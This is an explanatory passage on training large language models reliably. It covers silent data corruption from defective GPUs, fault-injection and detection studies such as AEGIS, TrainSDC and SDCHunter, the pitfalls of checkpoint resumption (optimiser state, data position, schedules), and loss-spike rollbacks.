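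In one of the two ByteDance papers, Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source in their cases because ECC protects it. But in the other, Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single bit that flipped in GPU memory without triggering ECC. The software saved a number in the forward pass, which calculates the model's outputs, and read back a different one in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

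The damage depends on which bit is wrong. For ordinary values, the hardware reads the bits of a BF16 number as:

```
value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa/128)
```

The number 1.0 has an exponent of 127, or 01111111 in binary, and a mantissa of zero. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

| Flipped bit | Exponent | Mantissa | New value | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
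| Lowest mantissa bit | 01111111 | 0000001 | 1.0078 | No |
| Highest exponent bit | 11111111 | 0000000 | infinity | Usually |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 00111111 | 0000000 | about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | Usually not |

The first error is the smallest possible in BF16 for a number of this size. The second error, an infinity, usually spreads through later calculations until the loss becomes infinite or NaN, which most training software reports. The third error shrinks the number by a factor of 2⁶⁴, but in a sum of thousands of products this only removes one term. It would be easier to notice if the number were a divisor, since dividing 1 by it gives about 2 × 10¹⁹.

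### Why defective chips pass diagnostic tests

A diagnostic test runs a fixed set of calculations and compares the results with known answers. It detects a fault only if the fault appears during those calculations, and many faults are intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained the same small language model with identical settings 50 times on one defective GPU, and the loss differed in only one run. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs. Some GPUs failed in every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

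Many faults also depend on the type of calculation. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication, using six number formats. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, but three failed in FP32 and three in 64-bit FP64. A stress test that only multiplied BF16 matrices would have missed all four faulty GPUs. One GPU failed in FP32 only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

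Trying to detect a fault can suppress it. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two GPUs fell, perhaps because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations. Restarting the machine can also suppress a fault. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with a known memory fault that passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

The vendor's diagnostics caught only two (25%) of the eight machines on which Lei and colleagues had seen SDC. An earlier ByteDance study had reported a detection rate of about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict testing their eight machines had passed before joining the cluster. The lower figure applies to a team that has already screened its GPUs and is considering whether to repeat the same tests.

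### Training on machines known to be faulty

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they showed silent data corruption. Some had begun to fail only after use in training. The team paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every calculation. The healthy machines all produced bit-identical results, so the team could attribute any difference to a hardware fault.

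The team repeatedly overwrote the faulty machine's results with correct ones to keep errors from accumulating. How often they overwrote the results determined what they could measure.

| Level | What the team overwrote | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Submodule (the attention or feed-forward part of a layer) | The output of every submodule | 12 of 15 machines returned wrong values, at very different rates |
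| Optimiser step | The weights after each step | The gradient error was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size |
| Training period | Nothing | The loss curves matched, but the weights drifted apart |

On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention forward pass were wrong on average. On most machines, fewer than one in 50,000 were wrong. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but there were too few wrong values to change the gradient much.

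In pretraining, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily from those on the healthy ones, while the loss stayed nearly identical. One machine, Node 13, matched its healthy partner exactly until about step 450 and then diverged quickly. Most faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the divergence and that the shape of the loss surface determines its speed. This matches Jordan's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights can matter as much as changing the seed. Since many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, drift alone is not evidence of a worse model.

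Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as those trained on healthy ones. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, using a different data-shuffling seed changed 6.7% of the answers, and all but one of the faulty machines changed no more than that. The model from one faulty machine scored 34.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 37.2% for the model from the healthy machine, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the fault caused the difference.

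Node 6 was the exception on CosmosQA. Its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model's accuracy was zero. Guessing among four answers would have given 25%, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid answers. The loss on two other machines spiked mid-run but recovered.

The size of the errors did not predict this outcome. In the pretraining test, Node 6's gradient error never exceeded 0.4%, less than a tenth of the largest on any machine, yet the machine with the largest error produced a model that scored 90.6% on CosmosQA. A rare error at a bad moment can do more damage than frequent ones.

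### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers can't choose when a real chip fails or which bit it gets wrong, so some create the errors themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. In a test on the smallest model, flipping a mantissa bit or the sign bit had no measurable effect on the loss. Flipping some of the exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN.

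Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass, because they go straight into the gradient. The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults. Faults in one calculation left the loss unchanged when they occurred at one step in 1,000, but raised it to 4.33 at one step in 100, 4.77 at one in ten, and 7.38 at every step.

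Gradient clipping prevented the worst damage, but a single very large value can make it erase the gradient for a whole batch. Clipping multiplies a large gradient by the clipping limit (usually 1) divided by the gradient's overall size. Computing that size requires squaring the entries, so one entry above about 2 × 10¹⁹ makes the result overflow to infinity in FP32. The multiplier then becomes zero, and so does every gradient. AdamW still moves the weights, but uses only its averages of past gradients. In a run that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one bad value can therefore discard the work of all of them for that step without producing NaN. Engineers should log the size of the gradient before clipping to catch this.

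To detect harmful errors, Altenbernd and colleagues track R, the typical size of the update in whichever group of weights is changing most. Their software repeats a training step if R changes too abruptly:

```
|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α · √ΔG)
```

Here μ is the average change in R during warmup, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With the team's choice of α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 times the usual change when ΔG is 1, but only twice the usual change when ΔG is 100. The rule never triggers if the gradient has not grown, so it can't catch errors that shrink the gradient.

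The team tested this on all three model sizes for 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every 100 steps. Without protection, the faults raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12. Repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to the fault-free level and slowed training by about 1%. But the team switched the faults off during the repeated step, so the test doesn't cover a chip that fails twice in a row.

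### Errors that change the loss least can last longest

The most harmful errors in the forward pass may be hard to see in the loss. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of two small language models (135 million and 124 million weights) and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of a layer caused a large jump that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused only a small jump but left the largest lasting change.

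Attention compares numbers called queries and keys to decide how much each token should draw on the others. It converts the comparisons into shares that add up to 1, then uses the shares to average the tokens' contributions. A wildly wrong key can give one token a share close to 1, but the output is not abnormally large because an average can't exceed the largest contribution. The model draws on the wrong tokens, and its weights adapt to that mistake.

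Xia and colleagues' protection, also named TrainSDC, has three parts. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It checks whether the numbers passing between layers grow unusually on one GPU compared with the others. If either check fails, the software repeats the step. The third part makes errors in the gradients less harmful by exploiting the BF16 format. If bit j of the exponent flips, counting from zero at the lowest bit, the number's magnitude changes by this factor, unless the result is too large or too small to represent normally:

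```
2^(2^j)     if the bit was 0
2^(−2^j)    if the bit was 1
```

A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards, much like FP16 loss scaling. This raises the exponent to 122, or 01111010, during the backward pass. Bit 4 is then 1, so the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536, which merely removes its contribution. Scaling does not help with the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in both cases.

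The team tested TrainSDC on two larger models, which used the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B but started from random weights. Each injection corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values, and the table shows the results for 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matched that of a fault-free run.

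| Model | Protection | Change in perplexity | Agreement | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama design, 1 billion weights | None | +4.04 | 94.2% | none |
| Llama design, 1 billion weights | TrainSDC | about 0 | 99.1% | 1.65% |
| Qwen design, 0.6 billion weights | None | +5.43 | 93.1% | none |
| Qwen design, 0.6 billion weights | TrainSDC | about 0 | 99.1% | 6.76% |

With 100,000 corrupted values, the unprotected models diverged, while the protected ones ended with a perplexity about 0.17 higher than without faults. The increases in the table are only about 2%. They look large because the models had trained on just 100 million tokens and their perplexity was still far worse than a finished model's, at around 230 as implied by the reported losses.

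Gradient scaling provided most of the protection when only ten values were corrupted. The check on numbers passing between layers caught 35% of these errors in the Llama model and 15% in the Qwen model. Xia and colleagues also tested Altenbernd and colleagues' method, which removed only about 40% of the lasting change in loss at this level. It slowed training by 11% to 12%, much more than the 1% its developers measured, so the slowdown from such a method seems to depend heavily on how engineers implement it.

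### How injected faults differ from real ones

Both studies injected errors far more often than hardware normally produces them, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests. Both also modelled temporary faults, whereas every defective GPU that Lei and colleagues confirmed had a permanent fault, with errors recurring at intervals ranging from seconds to days. Repeating a step may correct one error, but the chip remains defective.

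Real errors also take different forms. On one of Lei and colleagues' GPUs, a calculation that should have given about −8.6 × 10²⁰ sometimes returned nearly zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign and sometimes infinity. On another, a single faulty execution unit produced errors in a regular grid across the output, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. Randomly chosen bit flips would not produce that pattern.

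The location of the fault can differ too. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplications, but in Zheng and colleagues' sample, the first error appeared in plain matrix multiplication on only about 17% of the GPUs. On others, it appeared in attention, in normalisation layers or in code that moves data to the right part of the model. Injecting errors can show how a given error spreads, but not how often such an error occurs.

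### How AEGIS checks a run while it trains

Lei and colleagues found their 18 incidents with AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during normal training. It first looks for signs of an error that take little computation to detect. If a sign is inconclusive, AEGIS repeats the suspicious calculation while the GPU waits for data from other GPUs.

One kind of check uses checksums. If C is the product of matrices A and B, the sum of each row of C should equal the corresponding entry of A multiplied by the row sums of B:

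```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = A·B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |              | 43  50 |

row sums of B:               11, 15
A times these sums:          1·11 + 2·15 = 41,   3·11 + 4·15 = 93
row sums of C:               19 + 22 = 41,       43 + 50 = 93
```

If the chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97 instead of 93. For large matrices, the check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

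The checksum method is decades old, but rounding makes it unreliable in BF16 because the two sums never match exactly. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect errors reliably. GPUs usually add up BF16 products in FP32 and round only the final result, so AEGIS calculates the checksum from the FP32 values before they are rounded. In tests with injected errors, checksums taken after rounding worked equally well only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. Rounding may explain why checksums were unreliable for Ma and colleagues, though Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults in those machines lay outside the matrix units.

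The other kind of check uses work that the GPU does twice anyway. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. If the software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give exactly the same output, both results should match bit for bit. AEGIS stores a fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of calculation than the checksums and partly because AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of operations. A chip that made the same mistake both times would pass, but such a consistent fault is also easier to catch before the run.

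With this sampling, AEGIS slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. In smaller tests without sampling, the slowdown was at most 2.6%. AEGIS also detected a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

Lei and colleagues know of one defective GPU that AEGIS missed. Its error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. They looked for other missed GPUs by periodically repeating training tasks and examining unexplained crashes, but these searches can easily overlook a fault that appears in one run out of 50, so AEGIS may have missed more. AEGIS later detected errors on all eight faulty machines available for testing, but if it had originally found most of them, the result is weak evidence about faults it can't detect.

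AEGIS also issues weaker warnings when one GPU's checksum differs far more than its peers'. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspicious GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

### Finding the defective GPU after something goes wrong

When a loss spike or crash occurs, engineers usually suspect the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes. The code at the point of the crash was correct, but a GPU had miscounted some tokens earlier. In another case, at least six of ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster had loss spikes, at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so this pattern suggested faulty hardware.

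Repeating the job on a smaller cluster doesn't settle the question, because the number of GPUs affects the rounding. When Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, the loss differed by more than it did between healthy and defective GPUs. Their diagnostic system, SDCHunter, avoids this by making the training software fully deterministic, including the order in which GPUs combine their results. It then works in two phases:

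1. It divides the cluster into two halves that replay the same data from a recent checkpoint and compares fingerprints of the results that groups of GPUs exchange. If the comparison doesn't reveal which side is wrong, it adds a third copy on spare machines.
2. It compares every intermediate result in the suspicious group with those of a healthy group until it finds the first difference, which identifies the GPU.

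The first phase takes fewer than 100 training steps. The job can resume within an hour without the suspicious group, while engineers finish the second phase separately. SDCHunter slowed test runs by less than 4%. The deterministic software had no measurable effect on speed and cut debugging time by 70%, according to Zheng and colleagues. ByteDance had used the system to identify 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted.

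But SDCHunter starts only after someone notices a problem, and most of the incidents that AEGIS found gave no visible sign. Watching the loss and gradient size would have detected only 25% of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. Even that figure may be too high, since more than half of their 23 GPUs were discovered because they had disrupted a job.

A team without such tools can still check its GPUs by repeating some of their work on other GPUs. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 copies, this adds only 0.1% to the computation, but it finds rare faults slowly. If a chip makes an error in 1% of steps, the spare copy would take about 100,000 steps on average to catch it.

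### Whether corruption harms the finished model

Corruption can ruin a model, as happened on Node 6, but a model with zero accuracy will fail any test. It is much less clear whether corruption leaves hidden defects in models that still score well.

Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine. Lasting damage is less likely in a large run, which averages the gradients from many copies of the model. If one copy in 1,000 has a gradient error of 5%, the error in the average is roughly 0.005%. Extreme values remain extreme after averaging, since 10²⁰ divided by 1,000 is still 10¹⁷.

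The direct measurements are also limited. Altenbernd and colleagues measured the loss after at most 10,000 steps, and Xia and colleagues measured perplexity and token agreement in barely trained models. The ByteDance papers focus on finding defective GPUs and do not compare finished models trained with and without them. Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests come closest to measuring how a finished model behaves. Most faults in those tests changed the model's answers no more than a different shuffling seed did.

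That comparison is only partly reassuring, because models trained with different seeds can treat small groups very differently while scoring the same overall. If a hardware error acts like a change of seed, it can have the same effects, but it is no more likely to cause them than a new seed would be. A permanent fault could behave differently. A chip often handles the same layers throughout a run, so if its errors tend in one direction, they could add up as one-sided rounding errors do. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs produced errors smaller than 0.001, which would be very hard to notice.

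Researchers could test this by training a small model several times on a defective machine and several times on a healthy one, with the same seeds, then comparing the two sets of models on stress tests and on accuracy for each group. If the defective machine shifted the average result rather than only widening the spread, that would be good evidence of a hidden bias caused by hardware.

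## Stopping and resuming a run

Some hardware faults crash the run instead of corrupting it silently. Engineers then replace the machine and continue from a checkpoint, and the software has to restore everything the run held in memory when it saved that checkpoint. If the checkpoint lacks some of this information, or the loading code skips it, training usually continues without an error message. The loss may look normal again within a few hundred steps, even if the finished model differs from the one its developers meant to train.

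### How often large runs stop

Meta's pretraining run for Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributes about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Smaller jobs stop less often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs.

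*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs in late 2025. It reports 17 failures in 55 days, about one every three days. The cluster ran 224 multi-machine training sessions in 73 days, about three a day, so most sessions must have been started for reasons other than a failure. After some failures, the software retried automatically, typically every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 series, and only four of the series succeeded. Manual recovery had a lower success rate, 12.5%.

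Interruptions now waste less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, so the job lost about three days. Saving more often and saving once more before a planned stop both help. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that did both and lost much less progress on its next model. Neither practice ensures that the software restores the saved state correctly, and an automatic restart may happen when nobody is watching.

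### What a complete checkpoint holds

| Item | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training starts again from random weights, and the loss jumps |
| Optimiser state | AdamW takes steps of the wrong size until its averages refill |
| Schedule position | The warmup repeats and the learning rate returns to its peak |
| Data position | The run repeats early data and may never reach later data |
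| Random state | Dropout and shuffling no longer continue as planned |
| Loss scale (FP16 only) | The run skips steps or loses small gradients |

When a resumed run loses its place in the learning-rate schedule, the effect depends on the schedule. If a run uses a cosine schedule that falls to zero and stops after 80% of its steps, the learning rate should be about 10% of its peak when training resumes. If the software instead restarts the schedule from the beginning, the rate climbs to the full peak, about ten times too high. It will have fallen only to about 90% of the peak by the originally planned last step, so the finished model misses the long period of small steps that normally lowers the loss. The mistake is harder to see with a constant schedule because the only trace is a second warmup.

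FP16 training software usually adjusts the loss scale during a run. PyTorch's default scaler starts at 65,536, halves the scale and skips the update when a gradient overflows, and doubles the scale after 2,000 steps without an overflow. If a run had settled at 1,024 and the scaler restarted at 65,536, it would skip about six updates. If the run had settled above the default, the restarted scale would be too low for thousands of steps, and some small gradients would round to zero without warning.

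Losing the random state is probably harmless if it changes only which units dropout disables. It matters more when the software also uses the random number generator to shuffle the data. Suppose a run stops halfway through an epoch, and the software restores the data position correctly but shuffles the examples into a new order. It then skips the first half of the new order and trains on the second half. About a quarter of the examples appear twice in that epoch, and about a quarter don't appear at all.

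### Losing AdamW's averages

AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so an interruption that erases these averages changes the size of every step. Consider a weight whose gradient is pure noise with a mean of zero. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the numerator but not in the denominator. With β₁ = 0.9, the weight typically moves by this fraction of the learning rate:

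```
√[(1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁)] = √(0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 0.23
```

After a full reset, the weight moves by one learning rate, more than four times as far as usual, as in the first step of any run. Every weight moves by one learning rate at the same time, in a direction that depends on a single batch.

The software may also zero the averages but keep the step count. When that count is in the thousands, the bias correction has almost no effect, so it doesn't compensate for the zeroed averages. The table shows the typical step size for the same noisy weight in each case, as a multiple of the learning rate.

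| State after resuming | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully restored | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Averages and step count reset | 1.0 | about 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Averages zeroed, count kept, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.45 | about 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Averages zeroed, count kept, β₂ = 0.999 | 3.2 | about 2.2 | about 0.74 |

The last case is the most dangerous, because the average of the squares takes about a thousand steps to refill. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size normally moves by one learning rate per step, but here its steps would grow to about 6.6 learning rates around the twelfth step. The opposite mistake is to restore the averages and reset the count. The correction then enlarges averages that are already full, which makes the first step about a third of its normal size with β₂ = 0.999 and 2.2 times normal with β₂ = 0.95.

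Warming up the learning rate again removes most of the danger, because the optimiser's averages rebuild while the steps are still small. *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team deliberately discarded the optimiser state between two phases of training its largest model, which has 375 billion weights. The team then raised the learning rate from a ten-thousandth of its peak to the peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The training data also changed at that point, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of the reset.

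### How much a lost optimiser state matters

A small company, Kroonen AI, accidentally lost the optimiser state while training a model called Genesis. Robin (2026) explains in *The Optimizer State Bug* that the saving code was correct, but the loading code had been changed during an earlier debugging session to restore only the weights. The change avoided an error with old checkpoints that contained no optimiser state, but it stayed in place for all checkpoints. After a maintenance stop at step 8,500, training continued without crashing, but the loss rose from 1.1–1.3 to 2.0–2.5 and the size of the gradient fell from 0.5–0.7 to 0.2–0.3.

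The case shows how such a bug arises, but it is weak evidence of how much damage the bug does. Robin also reports a separate fault in how the software reassembled the weights. In the later attempt that Robin considers correct, the loss was already 2.68 at the first logged step. Training software normally computes a step's loss before it updates the weights, so missing averages can't have raised the loss that early. Wrongly loaded weights, different data or a change in how the program calculated the loss would explain the increase better.

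Controlled comparisons suggest that resetting the optimizer's state usually does little harm. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) reports interrupting the training of a small image classifier that used SGD with momentum. Accuracy was 86.1% when the software kept the momentum at each interruption, 85.5% when it lost it, and 85.1% when it zeroed it and warmed up again. These differences are not much larger than the noise between runs. In language models, *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) tested resetting AdamW just before the learning rate decays. The reset made the result slightly worse with the schedule shape that worked best.

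Resetting the optimiser state can even appear to help. In a small language-model experiment in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), the model whose optimiser state was reset had a lower loss after 2,500 more steps than the model that kept it. But the reset model also started a new warmup and learning-rate schedule, while the other continued on the old schedule, where the learning rate had probably almost finished decaying. The difference in loss may therefore have come from the learning rate.

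The evidence for regular resets is clearer when software stores the averages in very few bits. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that resets lowered the final loss with BF16 or 8-bit storage. In one 4-bit set-up, training failed to converge without them. Resets help because rounding can stop an average from falling. With β₂ = 0.999, one step can lower the average of the squares by at most 0.1%, which is less than half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. With ordinary rounding, the average can therefore rise after a large gradient but can't fall again, and the weight's steps stay too small until a reset. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) also reports gains from resets in game-playing agents, where old gradients soon become misleading.

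All these results concern overall loss or accuracy, but Ganesh and colleagues showed that the most recent batches can shift accuracy for a small group while barely changing overall accuracy. A reset near the end of fine-tuning is therefore more worrying than one early in pretraining, because it enlarges some of the last steps when little training remains to correct them.

### Repeated and missing data

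A data loader that has lost its position usually starts again from the first example. Suppose a run should take 100,000 steps and use each batch once, but stops at steps 20,000, 50,000 and 60,000. If the loader starts from the beginning each time, the run consists of four segments:

| Steps of the run | Part of the data used |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | first 20% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | first 30% |
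| 50,000 to 60,000 | first 10% |
| 60,000 to 100,000 | first 40% |

The run uses the first tenth of the data four times, the second tenth three times, the third tenth twice and the fourth tenth once. It never uses the other 60%. The log still shows 100,000 completed steps and the intended number of tokens.

If the engineers shuffled the data thoroughly, the missing 60% resembles the rest, and the model learns from less variety. If they grouped it by source or arranged it as a curriculum, the model may miss an entire language or subject. The overall held-out score would probably fall only slightly.

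Repeated data can itself harm a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated portion. For a fixed total of repeated tokens, that portion could be 0.01% of the training tokens shown 1,000 times or 1% shown ten times. The damage was greatest when the number of repeats was in a middle range. The team suspects that in this range the model can memorise the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity. The repetition disproportionately damaged induction heads, parts of attention that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

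*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) later found a similar peak. It held the repeated share at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each document appeared. At every model size, the loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeats also make training text easier to extract from a model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.

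In the example above, large parts of the data appear only two to four times, so the missing 60% is probably the bigger problem. By contrast, a run interrupted as often as Llama 3's would have 467 segments. If the stops came at random and the loader restarted each time, the longest segment would cover only about 1.5% of the data, and the model would train on the earliest examples hundreds of times. Engineers would notice that quickly, because the training loss would fall far below the held-out loss. With three stops, the drop in training loss might look like ordinary progress.

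A brief drop in training loss can reveal repeated data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodic dips in loss during the pretraining of a language model. The developers traced them to duplicates at about the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data. They found no measurable effect on training, which fits the view that a few repeats do little harm. After a restart, a similar drop with no matching fall in held-out loss suggests that the data loader is repeating data the model has already seen.

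To resume at the right place in its data, a run must save more than the number of examples it has used. PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader Tutorial* shows a loader that also saves the state of its random generator and of each worker (a parallel process that prepares data). Its example orders 12 numbers with a fixed seed. After six of them, a loader with no separate workers has used 4 but not 2, while a loader with two workers has used 2 but not 4. If a run switched from the first loader to the second and restored only the count, it would use 4 twice and never use 2. For this kind of dataset, PyTorch requires the same number of workers after a restart.

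Rolling back to an older checkpoint can also make a model miss data. The loader described in Cerebras' *Deterministically restart a dataloader* resumes from the latest saved position by default, so anyone who rolls back must change the position by hand. Otherwise, the older weights resume training from the latest position, and the finished model never trains on the data between the older checkpoint and that position.

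### Rolling back after a loss spike

Engineers also stop runs on purpose, most often after a loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's developers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. Jiang and colleagues count 17 loss explosions in the training of Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers lowered the learning rate before restarting.

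In recent open runs, developers have treated short and long spikes differently. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion weights, describes skipping the update when a spike is detected, mixing the affected data into later batches at random, and lowering the learning rate if the spike continues. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model, shows a narrow spike that the team left alone and a cluster of wide ones that triggered a rollback.

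For the models in *K2-Horizon*, the team measured each spike against the recent behaviour of the loss:

```
z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)
```

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of the loss from its recent median. The factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps. The team calls it a restart when a run resumes from the latest checkpoint and a rollback when it resumes from an earlier one. When a run resumes, the software erases the steps after that checkpoint from the final model's history. The table gives spike counts for the final history and for the erased parts.

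| Model or phase | Spikes kept | Spikes erased | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

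The largest rollback of the 7-billion-weight model discarded training on about 440 billion tokens, or 2% of its run. In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of the loss spikes were in parts of the run that were later discarded, so a loss curve that showed only the final history would make training look much more stable than it was. Anyone judging a run should also ask for the discarded parts.

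Spikes are hard to predict. In the largest model, the size of the gradient rose clearly only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the K2 Team suspects that this rise was already part of the spike. The team's automatic monitor therefore reacts after a spike occurs. Every 30 minutes, it checks for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2, then resumes from the last checkpoint before them. These thresholds are specific to one run, and engineers must change them if the normal loss changes.

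### Why a spike can return after a rollback

Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the K2 Team's largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again within a few steps in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared later. The software resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 stopped them. The team set no limit on such repeats because engineers can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself may be the problem.

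With the same data and settings, fully deterministic software would have produced the same weights and the same spike after the rollback to step 196,000. Small rounding differences presumably led the new attempt to different weights. A team that makes training deterministic, which helps find faulty chips, may therefore need to change something after a rollback, such as the data order or the learning rate.

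Particular batches can trigger spikes but rarely explain them fully. The developers of Mellum 2 traced two early spikes to text with abnormally little variety, such as one token repeated throughout. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) points out that PaLM's spikes did not return when its developers trained on the suspect batches again from different checkpoints. The K2 Team trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on identical batches at every step, yet the smaller model had about five times as many spikes.

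AdamW's running averages are one possible cause of loss spikes that recur after a rollback. AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. As gradients shrink during training, so does this average, which raises the effective learning rate. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that even on a simple valley-shaped loss, this rise can continue until the steps overshoot and the loss jumps. A rollback restores the same averages along with the weights, so the steps may soon overshoot again.

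Chen and colleagues tested batch skipping on language models with 162 million weights, using very high learning rates to provoke spikes. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

That result also points to a possible hidden bias. A rule that skips every batch with an unusually high loss removes more of the text the model predicts poorly, which may include rare languages or specialised subjects. Skipping 20 batches in a long run is very unlikely to matter, but an automatic rule could skip many more. Mixing the skipped data back in later, as in *Every FLOP Counts*, avoids most of this risk. Teams that skip data should log which sources it came from.

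Some failures build up too slowly for a short rollback to help. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in learning rate. The losses in each pair looked almost identical for most of the run, until the model with the higher learning rate deteriorated and never recovered. Before this happened, the logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, had drifted towards extreme values. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 rounding can change them. If two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, the second is 2.7 times as likely. If both logits rise by 600, BF16 rounds both to 600, and the tokens become equally likely.

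In five runs of a small model, keeping the last layer in FP32 prevented the failure, while BF16, which stores weights less precisely, made it happen sooner. Penalizing extreme logits also prevented it. These experiments used learning rates far above normal and no weight decay, so ordinary runs may be safer. But rolling back a few hundred steps would restore a last layer that had already drifted. Engineers can detect the drift by logging the average and overall size of the logits.

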